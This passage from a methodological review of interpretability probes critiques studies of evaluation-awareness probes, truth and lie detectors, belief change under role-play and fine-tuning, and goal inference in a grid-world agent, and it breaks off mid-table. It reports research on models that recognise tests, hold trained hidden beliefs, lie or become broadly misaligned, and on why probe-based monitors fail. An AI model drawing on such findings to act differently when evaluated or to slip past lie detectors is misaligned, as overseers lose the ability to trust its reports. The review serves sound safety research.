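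Four models are also too few for precise estimates, and Noël gives no confidence interval for the 0.8%. Such intervals can be wide. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated the reliability of a combined safety score from five models at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

Researchers also have to decide which wordings belong in the set. Kishore points out that a paraphrase is a different instrument if it changes what the prompt measures. Some of Noël's framings arguably do this. The private chat framing emphasises that nobody is recording or grading the conversation, while the agent framing emphasises a task in progress. Some of the variance Noël attributes to wording may therefore come from different ideas of what the opposite of an evaluation is. Closer paraphrases would probably give more consistent results, but the prompts in published studies differ at least as much as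 Noël's do.

Averaging over wordings cannot remove a bias that all the wordings share. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated graders, and neither the reliability nor the agreement with human graders revealed it.

### What remains of the two scaling studies?

Noël reanalysed both studies using their released data. Taking the best score from many layers inflates the result even when the probe detects nothing. Subtracting an estimate of this inflation lowered the correlation with model size in the study by Chaudhary and colleagues only from +0.600 to +0.561. Noël did not test whether the correlation holds with other wordings, which would have required running models of up to 70 billion parameters.

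Manek's finding about the best layer was less robust. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network's depth, and in one case across 83%, because several layers scored almost equally well. The best layer may still shift with size, but this measurement is too imprecise to establish that.

Noël also shuffled the labels in the contrastive pairs from Manek's study by randomly swapping which prompt in each pair was subtracted from the other. For four Qwen2.5 models under two ways of formatting the prompts, the resulting directions scored 70% to 116% as high as the published ones. One reason is that the test prompts labelled "testing" are multiple-choice questions, while those labelled "deployment" are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993, so a direction that tracks format can score well without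 detecting anything about evaluation.

The two studies more likely disagree because of their choice of models than because of wording. Noël attributes the disagreement to wording, which is doubtful because both studies appear to have used the same 203 contrastive pairs. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the Qwen family from their main analysis because its results looked anomalous. They reported in an appendix that Qwen scores did not rise with model size, as Manek also found, and suspected that the models had seen test data in training. But Noël found that the small Qwen2.5 models outscored the large ones under 18 of the 36 wordings, so the anomaly may have come from the prompts instead.

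Implementation details also matter. Noël tried 12 pipelines that all fit the published description but differed in things like which layers and tokens they included. The choice of pipeline accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point, changing the invisible characters that end each line reversed the sign of one of Noël's main results.

### Tests that look like tests

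*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines the format problem in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The usual training data contrast benchmark questions with casual user requests, so a probe can succeed by recognising either the purpose of a prompt or its format. Devbunova added the two missing combinations. The deployment prompts in benchmark format were user requests that a language model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The evaluation prompts in casual format were the opening lines of conversations from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark.

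Standard training used only benchmark evaluations and casual deployment prompts, while paired training used all four groups. The table gives the share of each group that the probe classified as evaluation.

| Training | Benchmark format, evaluation | Casual format, evaluation | Casual format, deployment | Benchmark format, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
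| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe evidently learned to detect format, and neither length nor formality explains its errors. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training groups, and rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

Paired training is a good fix in principle, because format no longer predicts the label. But Devbunova tested the paired probe on held-out prompts from the same four sources, so the probe could have succeeded by learning to recognise MuTual dialogues and to distinguish real benchmark questions from rewritten ones. When Devbunova tried it on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, it classified none of them as evaluation. A probe that had learned to recognise tests in general should have flagged some of them, unless the model itself did not recognise them as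 tests.

The labels are a problem here because they record where a prompt came from, while the researcher wants to know what the model takes it to be. A model might well mistake a user's request for a test if it is written as a multiple-choice question, and then the 94.5% would include cases in which the probe correctly read a mistaken belief. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that some models do make this mistake. When they had open models classify Devbunova's prompts, two of those that had done well on ordinary transcripts classified nearly everything in benchmark format as an evaluation. The best AUROC of any model was 0.622.

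*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was in an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The symbol was meant to label each prompt with the model's own view of it. Once told that it belonged to the family of models that do this, the model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but to only 5.0% on HarmBench, another benchmark, and to 14.8% of its answers to real users' messages. If the symbol tracks what the model believes, then whether a prompt comes from a benchmark or a real user is a poor label for that belief.

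Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether ten linear probes could predict the symbol. Four were contrastive probes with different wordings, and the other six learned from samples of reasoning, labelled by whether the model had mentioned an evaluation or a test question. None did so reliably. These results count against the probes, but not decisively. The researchers built the probes on the original model, and the extra training may have changed how the new model represents evaluation or tied the symbol partly to the format of the prompts.

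### When does removing a feature remove the property?

Another way to deal with format is to subtract its influence from the activations, which statisticians call residualising. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this with probes for types of reasoning in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 problems from each of three datasets, one for deductive reasoning, one for inductive and one for abductive (finding the best explanation), and gave them to Qwen3-14B. A linear probe identified the type with 100% accuracy. They then used regression to predict each activation from the dataset it came from, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. A probe on what was left scored about 33.5%, where guessing would score 33.3%.

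Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only format. But each type of reasoning came from a single dataset, so subtracting the effect of the dataset also subtracts the effect of the label. For the dataset alone, the regression's best prediction is the average activation for that dataset, which leaves

r = h − (average activation for problems of the same type)

Every type of reasoning now has an average of zero, and a linear probe can do no better than guess when the class averages are equal, as in the earlier example of two coordinates with matching signs. The accuracy would therefore have fallen to about chance even if the model represented the three types perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal. They suggest subtracting only the effects of answer options and response length, but they did not try this.

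Two other results are compatible with the model reasoning in much the same way on all three datasets, though neither is strong evidence. The model's written reasoning matched descriptions of the intended type in 42.5% of cases, slightly more than the 33.3% expected by chance. Steering the model from one type towards another helped it no more than random steering did (p = 0.286), but this test used at most 15 problems.

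Residualising removes less of a property's signal when the label and the format only partly overlap. Suppose the property y and the format f are each +1 or −1, with both values equally common, and their correlation is ρ. If one coordinate of the activation is exactly y, subtracting the effect of f leaves y − ρf. The gap between the class averages then shrinks from 2 to 2(1 − ρ²). If format and property agree in 75% of examples, ρ is 0.5 and three quarters of the gap remains. At 95% agreement, ρ is 0.9 and 19% remains. At 100%, nothing remains. The network represents the property equally well in all three cases, so a drop in accuracy after residualising is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap. One check would be to add an artificial signal for the property to the activations and see whether it survives residualising.

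The reverse mistake can happen when removing the property also damages something correlated with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied methods that train a probe for a concept and delete its direction from the activations. They proved that a probe that maximises the margin between classes can put weight on correlated features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. This happens if the correlated features help separate the cases closest to the boundary. Deleting the probe's direction then removes some of those features too. In their experiments, the stronger the correlation, the more the deletion hurt the network's performance on its main task, until the network was only guessing. So a network that does worse after such a deletion may not have been using the concept.

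It is safer to collect examples in which the property and the format disagree, as in paired training, than to try to separate the two afterwards. Sahoo and colleagues likewise recommend new benchmarks that use the same format for every type of reasoning. But controlling for format can fail when the property is a belief, because the model may base the belief on the format. If a model believes it is being tested because the question is multiple-choice, removing multiple-choice questions also removes the belief.

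Researchers can avoid this by keeping the format fixed and changing the belief another way. When Donnelly and colleagues told their model in a system prompt that it was being evaluated, the share of HarmBench answers with the symbol rose from 5.0% to 94.3%, although the questions were the same. A probe for the belief should also respond to that change, and across several wordings of the system prompt, since any one wording could introduce its own confound.

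## Do findings about beliefs hold up?

Probes for evaluation awareness went wrong partly because researchers labelled prompts by their source, when they wanted to know what the model believed. To judge a belief probe, they first need a standard for what counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

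- **Accuracy.** The beliefs that a probe reads from the state are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence.** A statement and its negation get opposite readings, paraphrases get the same reading, and the probe also works on statements joined by "and" or "or".
- **Uniformity.** The same probe works on different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- **Use.** The model relies on the state when it produces its output.

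Researchers can use a probe's outputs to test accuracy, coherence and uniformity, at least on the statements they chose. To test use, they have to intervene on the model. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model recommends taking an umbrella out in the rain. The researcher pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that activation as a belief. This is harder than testing whether a network uses a grammatical property, because the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. For example, a model needs accurate beliefs both to inform people and to deceive them, but it will write different things in each case.

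A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that it has found a model's beliefs. Researchers can only label settled questions, and the true answers to those are nearly always commonly believed and easy to verify online, so a probe that tracks either of those properties instead of truth would also score well. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, add the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can make accurate forecasts by reversing the tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts. Likewise, a probe can extract accurate answers from activations that the model uses differently.

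### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's knowledge through coherence alone. Labels are no help on questions that people can't answer, but even there a statement and its negation should have opposite truth values. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a yes-or-no question and makes two texts from it, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". It subtracts the average activation of each group, to remove the difference between the two endings, and fits a linear probe p that minimises the average of

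L = [p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second rules out the trivial solution of answering 0.5 every time, which adds 0.25 per question to the loss, while answers of 0.9 and 0.1 add only 0.01. Burns and colleagues assumed that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

In 2022, Burns and colleagues found that CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method seemed to recover what the model knew even when the model answered wrongly. The loss doesn't specify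 which of the probe's two answers means "true", so the researchers scored both options and kept the better one, which makes 50% the lowest possible accuracy.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, however arbitrary, instead of truth. For example, if "Banana" is added to one question and "Shed" to another, a probe can achieve that loss by tracking which word was added, even though the correct answer to both questions is "Yes".

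| What the probe follows | Cats are mammals: Yes / No | Paris is in France: Yes / No | Loss | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| The added word | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 |

In both rows, each pair of probabilities adds up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so both probes have the same loss. (A real probe only approaches 0 and 1.) A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers with the same loss, provided the confidence term treats 0 and 1 symmetrically.

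The theorems prove that rival probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. To follow the added word, the probe must output 1 for "Banana" with "Yes" and for "Shed" with "No". This is the same-sign pattern again. A linear probe cannot compute it from the word and the ending separately, so it can follow the word only if the network has already combined the two.

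Farquhar and colleagues added one of two words at random to prompts about film reviews and ran them through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. CCS's accuracy at detecting whether a review was positive fell to 50%. Across 50 runs that differed only in the probe's random starting weights, many probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Principal component analysis and k-means, two standard methods for finding groups in data, also found the word instead of the sentiment.

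In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion on whether the review was positive, and the probes predicted her opinion. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end. In a subtler test, Alice answered wrongly in the earlier examples whenever the topic was a company. Nearly half of the CCS runs then predicted Alice's wrong answer, though the other two methods remained accurate.

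A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the right answers, but the assumption meant to pick them out failed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes it as an implicit assumption that knowledge is the most salient feature left after normalisation. The assumption works like a prior, and the prompt can make it true or false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy improved when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally, but the method doesn't indicate which prompt to use.

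Burns argued that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and work out which was the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because predicting internet text requires keeping track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Nobody has counted the features to find out who is right. The accuracy that Burns and colleagues measured is still valid, but their explanation for it doesn't hold up. The predictions from CCS also matched those from principal component analysis, which ignores consistency, more often than the two methods' accuracies alone would explain, so the consistency condition probably contributed little.

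### Probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on plain statements paired with their negations, using LLaMA 30B. The probes reached a very low loss but an accuracy of 50–57%. At two of the three layers, they had mostly learned which statement contained "not", despite the normalisation meant to hide it.

Probes trained with labels also had problems. Levinstein and Herrmann reimplemented a method by Azaria and Mitchell, which trains a small nonlinear network on true and false statements about several topics and tests it on a different topic. The ranges below cover three layers.

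| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on negations from another topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe unaffected by the word "not" would be right on about 18% of the negated scientific facts, because it would misclassify the negated version of every statement it had classified correctly. The real probes did better than that, so the negation had some effect on their outputs, but they still did worse than guessing.

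Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded partly to this criticism. They used simpler statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and three sizes of LLaMA-2. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite for affirmative and negated statements. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in later layers, and later still they pointed the same way.

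A two-dimensional account by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, published in 2024 as *Truth is Universal*, can explain all three arrangements. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then approximately

h ≈ m + t·g + t·s·q

where m is an average that can depend on the type of statement, g is a general truth direction, and q is a direction along which truth reverses when the statement is negated. True and false statements differ by 2(g + q) if they are affirmative and by 2(g − q) if they are negated. How well a probe along the first difference ranks negated statements depends on

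(g + q) · (g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖²

The probe ranks negated statements correctly if g is longer than q, ranks them backwards if q is longer, and can't separate true from false ones if the two are equally long. Averaging the two differences cancels q and leaves g. On this account, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed because their training data gave them no way to distinguish g from g + q, and the model may still have represented truth.

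If this account is right, adding negated statements to the training data should help, but it raised accuracy only to 53–63%. One likely reason is that too few were added. For the test on scientific facts, Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 others, so q would hardly have cancelled. Marks and Tegmark added the negation of every statement about cities and found that this improved accuracy on other negated statements. Their probes also generalised better in larger models. In the two larger models, every method they tried exceeded 95% accuracy on Spanish translations after training only on statements comparing the size of two numbers.

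*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly proposes that generalisation to negations depends more on the language model than on the probe. But it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a much lower standard than a lie detector would need to meet.

### Which truth direction does the model use?

Marks and Tegmark also compared logistic regression with the difference of means, whose directions lie near opposite ends of the range that a ridge penalty produces. In the larger models, the two methods classified statements about equally well. To test whether the model uses these directions, Marks and Tegmark showed it Spanish words with translations, asked whether each translation was true, and added or subtracted the probe's direction. The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter model. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently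 as it did true ones, or the reverse.

| Training statements | Logistic: false to true / true to false | Difference of means: false to true / true to false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 |

The difference of means had much larger effects here, but its advantage was smaller and less consistent in the 70-billion-parameter model. A researcher who tried only logistic regression on the smaller model might have concluded that the model made little use of truth.

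The directions in the last row came from text that was neither true nor false and differed only in how likely its final word was. Yet the difference of means from this text had a larger effect than the one from true and false statements about numbers, which is a problem for the finding. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements used for the test, so it is hard to tell from the intervention which of the two caused the effect. Negated translations would make a better test, because the correlation was −0.89 for those.

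The evidence from classification is stronger. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be less likely, so likelihood alone can't explain why the truth probes worked across datasets. The claim that larger models represent something close to truth therefore held across changes of topic, sentence form and fitting method. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because all their statements were uncontroversial.

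### Whose beliefs does a probe read?

A truth probe may behave differently on statements that a deployed model produces in the middle of a conversation. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) argues that truth directions are sensitive to context. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) trained Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe on sentences written by a language model and judged the probe's accuracy too low for practical use. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that such probes may track the model's own judgment as it writes, which can differ from the facts. If so, a probe could detect beliefs accurately even if it often misclassified facts, but showing this would require independent evidence of what the model believed.

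Role-play makes the question clearer, because a model playing a flat-earther will say that the Earth is flat even though it normally says otherwise. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given while the model played one of 15 characters with false beliefs. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. Bürger co-authored the study, which retests a probe based on the earlier work by Bürger and by Marks and Tegmark.

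In the first column of results below, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. This makes the task too easy, because the false answers can be identified from the prompt alone. For the second column, the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt. The last two columns come from separate tests in which the true answer was less likely or broke an instruction. For example, the model had to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". All figures are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

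| Probe | Original prompts | Same character prompt | True answer less likely | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe, trained on plain statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.070 |
| Truth probe, trained in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

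The truth probes' training data included negated statements, as recommended under the two-dimensional account, but the probes still ranked the arithmetic answers almost exactly backwards. In ordinary training data, true answers also tend to be the ones that follow instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues broke that link by adding questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so their probe's perfect score on the instruction test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with the same character prompt is better evidence because its training data contained no characters, and it scored at least 0.900 on both other models. However, on Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the separate tests but only 0.171 with the same character prompt, so an unidentified confounder probably remains.

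The result also depends on how a lie is defined. Counting an answer as honest when it agrees with the character's beliefs would flip every label in the second column and turn an AUROC of 0.328 into 0.672. A sincere flat-earther who says the Earth is flat is not lying, so the "Did you lie?" probe might be tracking the character's point of view. That defence of the probe doesn't work for the arithmetic test, which has no character.

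Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), who introduced this probe in *Did you lie?*, similarly conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe. They studied 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, verifying the beliefs from the models' written reasoning and checking that they carried over to new tasks. Detectors based on activations worked better in more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but their performance dropped sharply on the models with trained beliefs. A language model that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible there.

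### Can training change what a model believes?

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth probes to compare ways of giving a model a different outlook. They wrote false claims that historical figures such as Darwin would have accepted, for example that a luminiferous aether transmits light. They scaled the probe so that the average false statement in its calibration data scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also presented the claims as the model's own statements, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and separately tested whether it reasoned from the claims.

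| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Change in probe score | Defends claims | Reasons from claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training teaches a model a character through a written constitution and self-descriptions. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow training, here on bad medical advice. The last row isn't fully comparable with the others because it used different claims. Its probe score is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, while its other two columns cover 13 categories of statement.

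Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play is shallow, and both the probe and the behavioural tests support this. The two measures rank the deeper methods differently. By probe score, emergent misalignment changed the model more than twice as much as Open Character Training did, but the model defended its claims slightly more often after character training. In role-play, the model was more likely to defend individual claims with higher probe scores, but the correlation was only 0.21.

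Training can also rotate the truth direction, so the researchers compared the original probe with probes retrained on each new model. The cosine similarity between the original and retrained probes was about 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after character training. The rise in score after emergent misalignment was at least as large with the original probe as with the retrained one. After character training, both probes scored the character's false beliefs as more true than before, but only the retrained probe scored modern truths as less true. The model's behaviour supports the retrained probe's result, because the model denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often after character training.

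The choice of layer mattered even more. A probe trained on plain text separated true from false statements in chat format with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but was at chance in layers 24 to 30. This may partly explain the AUROC of 0.628 that von Klinski and colleagues reported for a similar probe on the same model, since their procedure usually selected a layer near the middle.

The false claims that historical figures would have accepted scored 0.43 after training on in-character answers, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand. The probe therefore already scored these plausible falsehoods well above ordinary ones. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the probe may partly track plausibility, so the small change in the score is more informative than the score itself.

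In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) studied the side effects of teaching models false beliefs with invented documents. They found that the models also became worse at distinguishing real things from made-up ones unrelated to the documents. They measured this by comparing the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the model's next word, and with a truth probe. Training the chat model Qwen3-14B on the documents reduced the gap between real and made-up things from 87 to 31 percentage points by the first measure and from 30 to 10 by the second. Training the earlier base model instead and transferring the change in weights to the chat model left larger gaps of 70 and 19 points.

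However, the two measures differed on what had changed. The model's own word probabilities indicated that it had started to treat made-up things as real. The probe showed belief in made-up things rising only from 45% to 50%, while belief in real things fell from 76% to 60%. Both methods support the conclusion that the boundary had blurred, but any claim about which beliefs had moved depends on the method.

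### Truth or the model's preferred answer?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that many probes for correctness actually track how strongly the model favours an answer. An answer basin is the set of all continuations that give the same answer, and its mass is their total probability:

m(a) = sum of P(y | question) over all continuations y that give answer a

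If a model writes "4" with probability 0.3 and "The answer is four" with probability 0.2, and these are the only ways it gives that answer, that answer's mass is 0.5. According to the hypothesis, answers with more mass lie further along a direction shared across questions.

To test this, Yu and colleagues trained two sets of probes to prefer correct answers. One set learned from questions where the model strongly favoured the correct answer, and the other from questions where it strongly favoured a wrong one. They then compared both sets, on the same test questions, with a baseline that chose the answer with the highest average log-probability. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the first set beat the baseline and the second did worse.

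They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the target being the answer to which the model gave more probability mass. On a set of science questions, this probe chose the correct answer 78% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50% for the baseline. Steering gave a similar result in Gemma-3-4B, where a vector built to favour correct answers helped whichever answer the model already preferred, correct or wrong.

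These results are evidence against treating such a probe as a truth detector, but weaker evidence against the idea that it detects the model's beliefs. A model that confidently prefers a wrong answer may well believe that answer. Labels that favour the correct answer would then train the probe to pick what the model disbelieves, so the same reversal would occur if the direction represented belief.

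Belief and answer mass differ when a model is likely to say something it doesn't believe. Von Klinski and colleagues tested such a case with a prompt that rewarded wrong answers, making true answers less likely. A probe that tracked only answer mass should have ranked false answers above true ones. Only one of the earlier probes did, with an AUROC of 0.399, while three scored at least 0.98. Marks and Tegmark's results on negated statements also suggest that probes can track more than answer mass.

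Answer mass therefore can't fully explain probes trained on varied factual statements. It remains a serious alternative explanation for probes trained on correct and incorrect answers to questions the model usually gets right, because the correct answer is nearly always the one the model would give. Researchers can check for it by including questions the model tends to get wrong and prompts that lead it to give answers it otherwise wouldn't.

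## Do findings about goals hold up?

Researchers can test a belief probe on statements known to be true or false. Nobody has a comparable list of language models and their true goals, so researchers take their labels from the goal they wrote in the prompt, the model's later actions, or its choices between options. Using any of these as a label requires an assumption about how goals lead to behaviour.

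### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* why behaviour alone is not enough to determine what an agent wants. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

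Suppose someone sets an alarm for seven every night and presses snooze every morning. At least four pairs of reward and planner produce this behaviour.

| What the person values | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Getting up at seven | Plans well at night, gives in to tiredness in the morning |
| Setting alarms and pressing snooze | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Avoiding alarms and snooze buttons | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
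| Nothing | Sets the alarm and presses snooze out of habit |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some planner connects any reward function to any behaviour, because a planner may ignore the rewards altogether. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the proof already grants the observer complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation. Reversing the goal doesn't change the behaviour either, as long as the planner is reversed too. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then

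(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so a maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R act identically.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Any such program can be extended to calculate the person's behaviour, and a few more lines can turn that behaviour into a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Such empty explanations are therefore always close to the shortest possible. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so simplicity can't distinguish R from −R.

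The sensible explanation, that the person wants to get up but is weak in the mornings, probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong the tiredness is and when it outweighs the wish to get up. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. Their evidence is that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and even one person's judgment changes from one occasion to another, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine the answer. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

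Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals. People often agree when they judge one another's goals, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A common one is that people choose better options more often, with some random error. This rules out the minimiser, but it makes regular mistakes look like preferences. For example, someone who presses snooze every morning appears to strongly prefer snoozing. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the preferences.

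The theorem doesn't cover evidence from probes. Two networks may compute the same behaviour differently, and their activations could show whether each one looks ahead or follows fixed habits. But the researcher still has to decide which internal quantity counts as the reward and which belongs to the planner.

### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, avoided part of the problem by stating the goal in the prompt. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a grid written as text and asked it to reach a goal square by the shortest route, one move at a time. Averaged over five grid sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, about 87% of its moves were optimal.

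Even here the behaviour had more than one explanation. When the grid contained a useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It may have acquired a second goal, or, as the researchers suggest, it may associate keys with progress in games.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to recover the model's representation of the grid. Each probe received an activation h from the end of the prompt and the coordinates (x, y) of one square, and predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding. On 11×11 grids, a two-layer probe was right 75.7% of the time and a linear one 39.1%. They conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly.

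The design of the linear probe undermines this conclusion. Its preference for "goal" over "open" is

w · h + ax + by + d

Two grids might be open except for the goal, which is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Moving from the left square to the right one changes the probe's preference for "goal" by a(x_right − x_left), which is the same in both grids because it doesn't depend on the activation h. If the probe favours "goal" more on the left in one grid, it also does so in the other, so it must misclassify at least one of the four squares. This would be true even if the activation stored the goal's coordinates as two plain numbers. A fairer linear test would fit separate weights for every square, as the Othello researchers did, or predict the goal's row and column directly.

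The two-layer probe labelled 83–99% of goal squares correctly but also labelled neighbouring squares as goals, which Arghal and colleagues take as a sign that the model's own map is coarse. However, they had rebalanced the training data so that every type of square was equally common. If a grid has 60 open squares and one goal, rebalancing multiplies the odds of "goal" against "open" by 60. A square with a 5% chance of being the goal then gets a probability of about 76%, and the probe labels it as the goal. Some of the extra goal labels may therefore come from the prior that rebalancing gave the probe. The claim that the activations carry approximate positions is better supported, because the square the probe rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one, even on the largest grids.

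Arghal and colleagues next checked whether the model's moves made sense given its decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on that map, but 87% were optimal on the real grid, so the first figure alone isn't good evidence that the model acts on the map. They put more weight on the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, so the model may have pursued its goal with a faulty map.

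That figure needs a baseline, because an open grid often has two optimal moves out of four, so many wrong moves would be optimal even on an unrelated map. On 15×15 grids, 60.1% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map, and 61.1% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were optimal on the real grid. A map decoded from a different grid of the same size would be a suitable baseline. Allowing up to ten candidate positions for the agent and goal improved the fit, but adding candidates makes more moves count as optimal whether or not the model represented those positions.

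After the model wrote out its reasoning, the map's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout towards the next move. The result shows that the layout is harder to decode at the tokens they chose, but the model can still attend to the grid in its prompt. Their probes for the distance to the goal gave less consistent results.

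| Probe for distance | Average error before reasoning | Average error after | R² before | R² after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.40 steps | 3.13 steps | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Nonlinear | 3.16 steps | 2.67 steps | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The nonlinear probe's average error fell after reasoning and was the lowest of all the probes, but its R², which weights large errors more heavily, also fell and was the lowest.

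### Did the decoder read the plan or work it out?

Arghal and colleagues also trained small transformers to decode the model's next ten moves from three activations. These decoders had one, two or four layers and learned from 3,000 routes. The table gives the one- and two-layer decoders' accuracy on the next move.

| Decoder | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
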